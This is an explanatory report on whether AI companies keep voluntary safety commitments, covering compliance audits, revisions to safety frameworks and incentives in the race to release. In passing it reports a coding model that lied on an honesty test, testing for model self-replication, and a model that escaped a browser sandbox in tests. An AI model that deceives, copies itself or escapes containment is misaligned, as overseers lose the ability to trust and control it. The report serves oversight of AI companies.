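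A developer that spends two weeks on extra tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so each has a reason to test less than it thinks wise. A company's own policy doesn't solve this problem, but if all six signers of a joint promise accept the same delay, none of them falls behind the others. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said developers were "moving together as one". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a critic of self-regulation, agrees that the race between developers drives unsafe decisions. The accord can slow that race only while each signer believes the others are keeping their promises, and without published audits they have little way to check.

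## Whether companies have kept their promises

AI companies have kept some of their safety promises and broken others, and outsiders cannot check many of the rest. The best evidence concerns the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024, because researchers have had time to compare them with what the companies did.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 15 companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They turned the wording of the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and judged every company on each one. A company passed an indicator only if the researchers found proof in documents it had published itself by 31 December 2024. They did not use news reports, leaks or outside analysis.

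One of Salesforce's marks shows how the scoring worked:

1. *The promise:* Companies would "include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". A bug bounty is a reward for outsiders who report flaws.
2. *The search:* The researchers collected the company's policies, technical reports and blog posts, and used an AI search tool to look for more.
3. *The evidence:* Salesforce took credit for having a bounty program but did not specify that the program covered its AI systems.
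4. *The mark:* Two researchers scored each indicator separately and gave a quotation to support each score. If they disagreed, the whole team settled the mark. Salesforce got a zero.

The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 marks, or 76%. Since about half the final marks were passes, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments and to differences in how much detail companies published.

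The companies passed 256 of the 480 indicators, or 53%. Wang and colleagues give the average as 52%, 53% or 54% in different versions of the paper's abstract. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. Average scores varied even more between the eight commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with a score of zero |
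|---|---|---|
| Identify AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 1 |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | 0 |
| Research harms to society | 55% | 0 |
| Share information about risks | 53% | 0 |
| Test models for dangers | 35% | 6 |
| Help with society's greatest problems | 35% | 5 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 |

Companies scored lowest on the commitment about model weights, with an average of either 17% or 23%. The paper gives two different scores for Palantir, a data-analysis company. Its text lists Palantir among 11 companies with no points, which makes the average 17%, but its tables give Palantir all three points, which raises the average to 23%.

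The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The scores support this explanation. Six of the first seven signers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are large developers. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the later signers.

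### How the method affects the scores

The study fails a company on an indicator when it has disclosed nothing about it, which lowers the scores. Companies promised to report publicly on their models but never promised to publish proof that they were keeping their other commitments. A company may also have good security reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. A zero for weight security therefore means only that the researchers found no public evidence of protection. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company passed each weight-security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

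The study also accepts companies' descriptions of their own conduct, which raises the scores. For example, OpenAI received both points for bug bounties. But a year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cited a complaint by independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that OpenAI's bounty program excluded problems with its models. OpenAI may have changed the program before the study's cutoff or earned the points in another way. Meta received a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

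Some companies passed indicators that did not apply to them. Only eight of the 16 made models that produce audio or images, but the other eight received full marks for identifying such content. Excluding those eight lowers the average score for that commitment from 92% to 84%.

Every indicator counts equally, so joining an industry forum adds as much to a company's score as having a program to catch employees who steal model weights. This raises the overall average. For the three commitments most closely tied to preventing severe harm (testing, model weight security and rewards for reporting flaws), companies passed 39 of 128 indicators, or about 30%. But equal weighting slightly lowers the scores of OpenAI and Anthropic, which each passed seven of the eight indicators in those areas.

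The evidence ends in 2024, so the scores may now be too low for companies that have since published more and too high for those that have since broken promises. More than half of the 12 companies with safety frameworks announced them in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Apple signed only five months before the cutoff.

The researchers may also have penalized companies for not doing things they had never promised. Many of the commitments applied only to new models more powerful than those already on the market or, for companies that signed in September 2023, than their own best model. The researchers scored each company's flagship model whether or not it met that condition, which could lower the scores of companies that had released no model that did.

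These choices probably exaggerate the gap between the best and worst companies, because they give credit for published claims nobody has checked but not for precautions a company has taken without publishing them. The ranking of the commitments is easier to trust. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review used a different method in 2024, asking the first seven signers what they had done. As Wang and colleagues note, Heikkilä also found more evidence of progress on watermarks than on sharing information or rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

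### Whether the Seoul signers published safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because the 16 original signers had until February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks.

The Midas Project (2025) announced nine days after the deadline that ten of the 16 companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave six companies an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from the months after the deadline, shows that ten of the 16 had published a framework, although xAI's was only a draft. At most ten companies therefore met the deadline.

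The frameworks also had to contain the promised limits on risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which frameworks had thresholds for dangerous capabilities and conditions for halting a model's development or deployment. The table applies its findings to the original 16 signers.

| Position in December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework with capability thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
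| Framework without at least one of these | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| A related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Nineteen months after the Seoul summit, only six of the original 16 signers therefore had a framework with all three elements. Magic and Nvidia, which joined later, had also published frameworks, but METR found no conditions for halting deployment in either.

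Outside reviewers have criticized the frameworks' quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 54%.

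A low score in that study does not prove that a company broke a promise, because no company promised in Seoul to meet the standards of a nuclear plant. The study also examined what companies wrote, not what they did. Most relevant here, it found that many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important actions. A company whose framework says it "may consider" pausing development can continue development without breaking its promise.

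In July 2026, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the newest broad audit, its *AI Safety Index*. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The other five scored lower, and three of them (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) failed.

Those grades cover much more than whether companies keep their promises. For example, the reviewers considered whether each company had answered the institute's survey and whether it had endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. But the index has a separate entry on the Seoul commitments, which seven of the nine companies had signed. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still not published a framework almost 16 months after the deadline.

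The other five signers in the index had published frameworks. The index lists Anthropic's and Meta's as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's rating relies on the company's own survey answers. Several companies have weakened their promises to pause, so implementing a framework may now require less than it once did.

### Safety reports that came late

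A safety report is most useful when a model comes out, because customers and outside researchers can then check for known dangers before many people rely on it. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025. It published a safety report 22 days later, on 16 April, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. The report did not mention outside testing. On 28 April, Google added that outsiders had tested the model, but did not name them.

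PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, says the delay violated the spirit of the Seoul commitments. The 2023 commitment to report on new models also set no date, so Google could argue that it had broken neither promise. Its silence about who had tested the model is harder to defend, because companies had promised in Seoul to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders played in assessing risks. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google would not answer direct questions about whether it had given the model to American or British government testers.

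In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust, Fortune reported. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked the model. But Google said it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release. Testing after release can still find problems, but too late to protect the first users from them.

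A similar dispute followed Google's update to Gemini 3 Deep Think on 12 February 2026. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". The Midas Project reports that the updated system scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. It later added that it had done further safety tests before the launch.

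A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. The Midas Project suspects that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model. If so, people had used a new frontier model for seven days while Google referred questions to a report on an older one. Google may still have kept its promise to evaluate the update, but outsiders had no results they could use to check.

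More recently, the Midas Project found no published risk assessments for OpenAI's Astra models, including on the danger of losing control of a model, although the company had committed to publishing them (Forlini, 14 September 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Unlike Google's delay in 2025, this accusation could have legal consequences, because California's SB 53 has since taken effect.

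Missing reports are even more common in China. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese companies since 2021 and found published safety results for 31. Only nine models had results published by the day of release. Z.ai and MiniMax, two of the nine companies, signed the Seoul commitments, but most of the others did not. The companies may have tested more models privately, and the count includes models from before the Seoul summit, so it does not show how often Z.ai and MiniMax broke their promises.

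### Tests and limits that companies set aside

xAI missed two deadlines for its framework. It published only a draft by the Seoul deadline in February 2025, and then missed its own deadline of 10 May for the final version, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. The company published a fuller framework in August, six months late.

That framework set an unusually clear limit. According to the Midas Project, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for writing software.

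This excuse is weak because a coding model can run commands and change files, so a lie about what it has done could be more dangerous than a lie in a conversation. A company may have good reasons to exempt some models from a test, but it should write the exemption into its policy before releasing a model that fails the test. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that xAI still had no procedure linking its thresholds to deployment decisions.

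Other promises about testing were too vague to judge as clearly. In the 2023 commitments, companies agreed to give "significant attention" to whether models could copy themselves. A year later, Stein-Perlman told Transformer that Meta and Microsoft did not appear to test for this. Meta replied that it tested its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which could be a first step toward self-replication. That testing may have been a reasonable substitute, but it does not show whether a model can find a new server, copy its weights there and keep running.

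A company can also keep a promise to test its models but rush the tests. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week in 2024. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI told the Post that it had not cut corners. The 2023 commitments required testing before release but set no minimum time, so a rushed week of tests would satisfy them.

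### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The promise seemed easy to measure. The company set up a team called Superalignment to do this work, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike.

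Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Several people familiar with the team told Fortune that month that it had never received the promised share, and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors. OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its research groups. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Leike that the company had much more to do on safety and said it was committed to doing it.

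OpenAI's promise was less precise than it looked, because the company did not publish how much computing power it had in July 2023 and outsiders do not know what a fifth of it was. If it had 50,000 processors, for example, the pledge would have covered 10,000. That would be only 1% of the total if the company owned or rented a million by 2026. The pledge should therefore have become easier to keep as the company grew.

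The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still say it is keeping the promise through safety work elsewhere in the company. To show this, it would have to publish the size of the original pledge, the amount it has used so far and what it counts as research on the problem. Without that information, the accounts of the team's members are the best evidence available, and they suggest OpenAI broke the promise during the ten months the team existed.

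### Which promises companies keep

Companies are most likely to keep a promise when doing so is cheap, easy to see and close to what they already planned to do. The marks that Wang and colleagues gave for sharing information show how compliance falls as a promise asks for more:

- All 16 companies had joined a group that could share safety information, because all of them belonged to a government-run consortium.
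- Nine showed that they shared such information with other companies.
- Seven belonged to a group that showed it exchanged information about risks.
- Two, OpenAI and Anthropic, showed that they shared private information with the government, through their testing agreements.

All 16 companies publicly described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models, but only five published the results of safety evaluations. Eight companies showed that they had used outside experts in testing, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their tests covered every danger named in the commitments.

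Publishing a safety framework was a small step for companies that had already begun writing one. METR notes that the first such policy appeared in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. A company with a finished policy could meet the main deadline without doing anything new, while Mistral and Z.ai would have had to write one from scratch.

Companies have the worst record on promises that require computing power, delay a product or show outsiders something unflattering. OpenAI's pledge to the Superalignment team would have taken processors away from other work. xAI would have had to hold back a finished model to stay within its honesty limit. To publish Gemini 2.5 Pro and its safety report on the same day, Google would have had to delay the model by three weeks or finish the report sooner.

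Companies also score badly on promises about internal security, but the evidence here is much weaker, because a company that guards its model weights well and discloses nothing gets the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found a similar problem with the AI Elections Accord, a 2024 pledge by technology companies to limit deceptive AI content in elections. Several signers gave little detail about what they had done, and outsiders often could not verify the progress that others reported.

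Judging by the record, most of the six signers of the White House accord will probably take the easy, visible steps of hiring an auditor and announcing a timeline by 31 December 2026. Keeping the commitments will be harder when an auditor finds a serious weakness shortly before a release, because fixing it could mean a delay and the accord does not clearly require the company to publish the finding.

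## How companies rewrite their own safety policies

A company writes its own safety framework and can change it. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its framework between September 2023 and May 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four between May 2024 and April 2026. Some revisions added duties, but others weakened the most demanding promise in these documents, to stop work on a model that the company cannot yet make safe.

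### How a framework works

A typical framework has four parts. The rules on cyberattacks in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrate how they fit together:

1. *A capability threshold.* A model reaches the "High" level if, for example, it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach "Critical" is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
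2. *A test.* OpenAI runs automated tests and sets a warning score for each in advance. Experts may then investigate further. The company runs the tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests.
3. *Safeguards.* A High model needs protection against theft during development and against misuse before release. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it.
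4. *A promise to hold back.* OpenAI will not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At Critical, it promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

Reaching a warning score does not stop anything automatically. A group of OpenAI leaders weighs the scores alongside other evidence and recommends what to do. Top management can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

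OpenAI had to apply its rules for the Critical capability level for the first time in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

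OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). In tests led by experts, the model had combined previously unknown flaws to break out of a browser and run commands on the computer. By the time it confirmed the rating, OpenAI had restarted the large run and judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. In a test of attempts to bypass safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so other protections have to catch the requests it doesn't refuse.

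Development slowed but did not halt, because OpenAI continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. In its defense, the company confirmed the rating only after setting new security requirements, and its promise to halt lasts only until it has specified adequate safeguards. But anyone who read "halt further development" in 2025 would probably have expected more than a partial pause.

### What the companies changed

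| Company and date | Old duty | New duty | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Run full tests for dangerous abilities every three months | Run them after six months of improvements or a fourfold rise in effective compute | Frequent deadlines left too little time for thorough tests |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Guard model weights against insiders, except highly sophisticated ones working for a state | Make exceptions for all sophisticated insiders and all those working for a state | The few employees able to steal a model do not change the risk much |
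| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | Delay only in certain cases that depend on rivals | If one company pauses alone, the least careful developers may set the pace |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release nothing above "medium" risk | Release a High model once its safeguards are sufficient | The "low" and "medium" levels played no practical role |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Track persuasion as a severe risk | Handle persuasion through other policies | Persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm |
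| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Apply the strictest rules at the capability levels it had first defined | Apply them at more sharply defined levels | To identify the threats that need the strictest governance |
| Meta, April 2026 | Stop developing a model if it cannot reduce a critical risk | Take the measures listed in a table | Meta describes the new framework as more rigorous |
| xAI, August 2025 | Follow draft rules that covered only models not yet in development | Follow a fuller framework for models such as Grok | The draft was a first version that xAI had promised to update |

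Anthropic made the largest change. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its original policy, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work could not keep up. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy linked each level of capability to the protections needed to keep risk acceptable.

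The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that can greatly speed up AI research, for example, Anthropic promises to monitor its own development work closely and to fund ambitious security projects. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" such recommendations unilaterally.

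Under the same revision, Anthropic now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It must hire an outside reviewer if the report covers its most capable models and omits information that a safety researcher would need. It also promises to publish any policy change by the day it takes effect, while SB 53 allows 30 days. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. These changes make Anthropic's decisions easier to criticize, but they don't oblige the company to stop.

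In 2025, OpenAI replaced a fixed risk limit in its safety policy with its own judgment. It had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). It now decides whether safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Fortune found safety experts split over OpenAI's changes to its Preparedness Framework, though several praised the company for publishing them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework covers only dangers that people have already identified and can measure.

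OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Astra reached that level before the update, so the rules for OpenAI's most dangerous class of model were, by its own account, out of date when it first needed them. The company was rewriting the document in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says the company was still working on a framework for its new practices.

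Google DeepMind's latest revision of its safety policy mostly added protections. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, credits the April 2026 version with stronger security against insiders and well-funded criminals. Anthropic, by contrast, had loosened its rules on insiders a year earlier. The analysis also finds that Google still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability. The September 2025 version of Google's policy, *Frontier Safety Framework*, set no explicit limit on acceptable risk from models that might undermine human control, because the company considered its thresholds for that danger exploratory.

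Meta's revision had mixed effects. Under the *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, a model crossed the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that gave criminals the same help as a rival's product might not have counted. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced Version 1.1, covers more models because a model only has to "substantially contribute" to such a scenario.

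Meta's old safety policy said the company would "stop development" if it could not reduce a critical risk, and then take further measures. The corresponding sentence in the new version refers only to measures listed in a table. How much Meta has weakened its promise depends on whether those measures still include stopping development. In its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta calls the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous".

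xAI promised less from the start. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) did not apply to any model that the company was then developing. The August 2025 version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), described thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". In June 2026, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) committed the company to a full risk assessment at least once a year. A developer that releases several models a year could meet that requirement without doing a full assessment of each one before release.

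Some companies now keep their voluntary policies separate from the documents they write for regulators. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53, and Anthropic also addresses the act's requirements in a separate document. The legal duty to follow a framework may therefore not cover every promise in the better-known voluntary policies.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

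OpenAI and Anthropic both make some promises conditional on what other developers do, but in different ways.

OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so and conclude that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune wrote that OpenAI might release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, but did not mention these conditions.

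Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a careless rival's block 60%. If OpenAI could show that the harm was already possible with the rival's model, the clause might let it drop to 61%, since it would still be more careful than the rival. A third company with the same clause could then weaken its safeguards too, and the least careful developer would end up setting the standard for everyone.

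Anthropic's clause concerns delay. The company promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, in two situations:

- *Anthropic is clearly ahead.* It will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- *Every relevant competitor has strong safety measures.* It will wait until its own are at least as good.

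Neither promise applies in a close race against even one careless competitor, which is when a delay would hurt Anthropic most and when the public might most want one. But if Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks anyway, the policy requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report. Anthropic must also acknowledge publicly if it considers the total risk high.

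Anthropic has since clarified that it may also pause in any other situation if it sees fit. It could always do so, and the clarification contains no commitment that outsiders could hold it to.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute concluded in its July 2026 *AI Safety Index* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. Some companies cited their competitors' conduct. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the weakened pledges as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

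Reviewers for the 2026 AI Safety Index grade companies on areas including risk assessment, governance and transparency. Anthropic received a C+ (2.66), OpenAI a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind a C (2.01), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. All nine companies did worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of far more capable AI, and none scored above a C- in that area.

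These grades are expert opinions about companies, and a C+ does not certify that any particular model is safe. The finding on pauses is easier to check, because the frameworks are public:

- *Anthropic:* The documents clearly support the finding. A general duty to pause became a duty to delay in two situations.
- *OpenAI:* They partly support it. OpenAI dropped its "medium" limit and added the clause on rivals, but it kept the promise to halt development of a Critical model. It slowed Astra's development two months after the index stopped collecting evidence.
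- *Meta:* The promise to stop is no longer in the sentence where it used to be, although the threshold for action is now stricter.
- *Google DeepMind:* The finding is hardest to confirm here. METR still found conditions for halting development and deployment in Google's framework in December 2025. The best-known changes of April 2026 added protections, and the index's summary does not identify which promise the company weakened.

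"Weakened or voided" is therefore a fair description for Anthropic, but the phrase covers very different changes. The index also criticizes the companies for retreating from their commitments while publicly calling for a pause. A company can consistently do both if it thinks a pause works only when everyone joins.

### Why each company gains by releasing first

Suppose two companies are about to finish similar models, and each can either complete its safety work first or release early. If they release at the same time, each earns $10 billion. If only one releases early, it takes $5 billion of business from the other. Each early release also costs each company $3 billion on average, because it could lead to an accident that damages trust in the whole industry.

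If A releases early and B holds back, A earns 10 + 5 - 3 = $12 billion, and B earns 10 - 5 - 3 = $2 billion. If both release early, neither is first, and each earns 10 - 3 - 3 = $4 billion.

| Profits in billions of dollars | B holds back | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A: 10, B: 10 | A: 2, B: 12 |
| A releases early | A: 12, B: 2 | A: 4, B: 4 |

A earns $2 billion more by releasing early, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both release early and earn $4 billion each, although they would prefer the $10 billion they could have earned if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

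A penalty changes the result if its expected cost to a company exceeds the $2 billion the company gains by releasing alone. If a $3 billion fine were guaranteed, releasing alone would bring in $9 billion, less than the $10 billion from holding back. If the authorities catch only half of all violations, the fine has to exceed $4 billion. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not change the result.

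An unverified promise does not help either, since each company still earns more by breaking it. But suppose each can inspect the other's preparations and will release at the same time if it sees the other about to cheat. A cheater whose rival notices in time earns $4 billion instead of $12 billion. If the chance of being noticed is *d*, cheating earns an average of:

12 - 8*d* billion dollars

That is less than $10 billion whenever *d* is above 25%, so in this example the promise holds if inspections catch just over a quarter of cheaters in time. The audits promised under the White House accord could serve this purpose if the signers published them.

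In reality, some differences make cooperation easier. Companies release models every few months, so a company that cheats today can expect its rivals to retaliate next time. A company may also hold back for its own sake. If an early release would cost it $6 billion instead of $3 billion, it would earn only $9 billion by going first. OpenAI may have been in that position in August, because a second escape soon after the Hugging Face breach could have been far more damaging than a delay.

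Other differences make cooperation harder. There are many more than two developers, and a promise among six American companies does not bind a Chinese one. If the first company to automate its research gains a permanent lead, it does not have to fear retaliation. Competitors who agree to delay their products may also have to worry about antitrust law.

The model also leaves out the public, which would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. If releasing an AI system early did almost no harm to the companies themselves, they would have little reason to make a mutual promise, however dangerous the system was to everyone else.

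### The case for revising the policies

Companies wrote their first frameworks with little experience of dangerous models, and some of the rules did not work. When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it found it had finished one round of tests three days late. It had promised a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale, but its methods could not measure such a margin reliably. It later decided that its threshold for models able to copy themselves and survive independently was too low to justify the strictest protections then planned. Keeping rules like these would have wasted effort on deadlines and measurements that did little for safety.

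This is a good argument for changing tests and thresholds, but it does not explain why Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. The company justifies that change by pointing to competition. If one developer stops while others continue, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

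The argument is strongest for a long pause by a company that really is more careful than its rivals, and much weaker for a short one. OpenAI, for example, paused part of its training for two weeks in August and remains one of the leading developers. Every company can also persuade itself that it is the careful one. When Anthropic changed the policy, it acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

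Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking its word. The person who led the rewrite responds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. The post concedes that many people still thought Anthropic had committed to pause even if others did not, and that the company is responsible for that impression. In a LessWrong comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic calls the move from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "massive". Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless.

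Anthropic's policy allowed revision, as its defenders say. But a promise to pause is useful to employees, customers and governments mainly because it applies even when pausing is expensive. They should not have relied on the promise if the company may withdraw it once competition makes pausing expensive.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to have switched roles by August. OpenAI was slowing down, while Anthropic said its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

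Both companies now want rules that bind their competitors too. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Anthropic's revised policy says that outside bodies, possibly under national regulation, should decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and proposed a law that would make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If every American lab had to wait, none would lose business to another by waiting, though developers in other countries could still move first.

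## Whether voluntary commitments change what companies do

A company can keep a promise without changing anything it does. In July 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that outside experts would help test its models before release. It had already used more than 50 experts to test GPT-4, which came out that March. If OpenAI tested its next model the same way, it kept its promise, but the promise may have had no effect. A broken promise can still change what a company does for the better. If a company pledges 20% of its computing power to safety research and delivers only 8%, it might have delivered 3% without the pledge.

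We therefore can't determine from compliance scores whether commitments work, because that depends on what the companies would have done if they had promised nothing.

### What companies would have done anyway

Researchers can't observe what a company that signed a pledge would have done without signing it. Comparing companies that signed with companies that didn't is misleading if careful companies are more likely to sign.

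Suppose ten careful AI developers have outsiders test 80% of their models, and ten careless ones have outsiders test 30%. Eight of the careful developers and two of the careless ones sign a pledge to use outside testers, and none of the 20 changes its behavior.

- Signers: (8 x 80% + 2 x 30%) / 10 = 70% of models tested
- Non-signers: (2 x 80% + 8 x 30%) / 10 = 40% of models tested

The signers are 30 percentage points ahead, although the pledge did nothing. Researchers call this problem selection.

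Looking at the signers before and after they sign doesn't solve it. Suppose customers start asking for outside tests, and the next year every developer's rate rises by 10 points. The signers go from 70% to 80%, which looks like success until we notice that the non-signers went from 40% to 50%. A better method subtracts one change from the other:

(80 - 70) - (50 - 40) = 0

This method gives the right answer only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the pledge. If the signers joined because they had already hired testers for the following year, the estimated effect of the pledge would include an improvement that would have happened anyway.

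Selection can also make an effective program look ineffective. Companies with poor records may be the most eager to sign because they most need the good publicity.

### What the AI record shows about cause

The 2023 White House commitments are hard to evaluate in this way because every company that Wang and colleagues scored had signed them. Those that signed in July 2023 scored 24 points higher on average than those that signed in September. The two groups signed less than eight weeks apart, and the researchers counted evidence up to the end of 2024, so both had well over a year to act. The difference in timing can't plausibly explain so large a gap. Most of it probably reflects how the companies already differed before signing.

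Comparisons with non-signers are even weaker evidence. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, only two had not signed the Seoul commitments. One of them, DeepSeek, received a failing grade, but so did two signers, xAI and Mistral. DeepSeek also operates under Chinese law, so nobody can tell how much of its grade comes from not having signed.

The best evidence that a promise changed something comes from the Seoul deadline. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published safety frameworks in the first half of February 2025, just as the deadline arrived, although xAI's was only a draft. Six companies in three countries are unlikely to have picked the same fortnight by chance, so the timing is fairly strong evidence that the promise affected when they published. It is weaker evidence that they would never have published otherwise, because the European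 Union was then drafting a code of practice under which companies would produce similar documents. We can infer little from it about whether the companies made their models safer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise can't have prompted theirs.

The testing agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, also gave officials more access to unreleased models. The evidence for this is strong, because no federal law gives the center a right to see such models, and without an agreement it would probably have seen few or none. It is unknown whether the tests led a company to delay or fix a model, since the center has stopped publishing its results.

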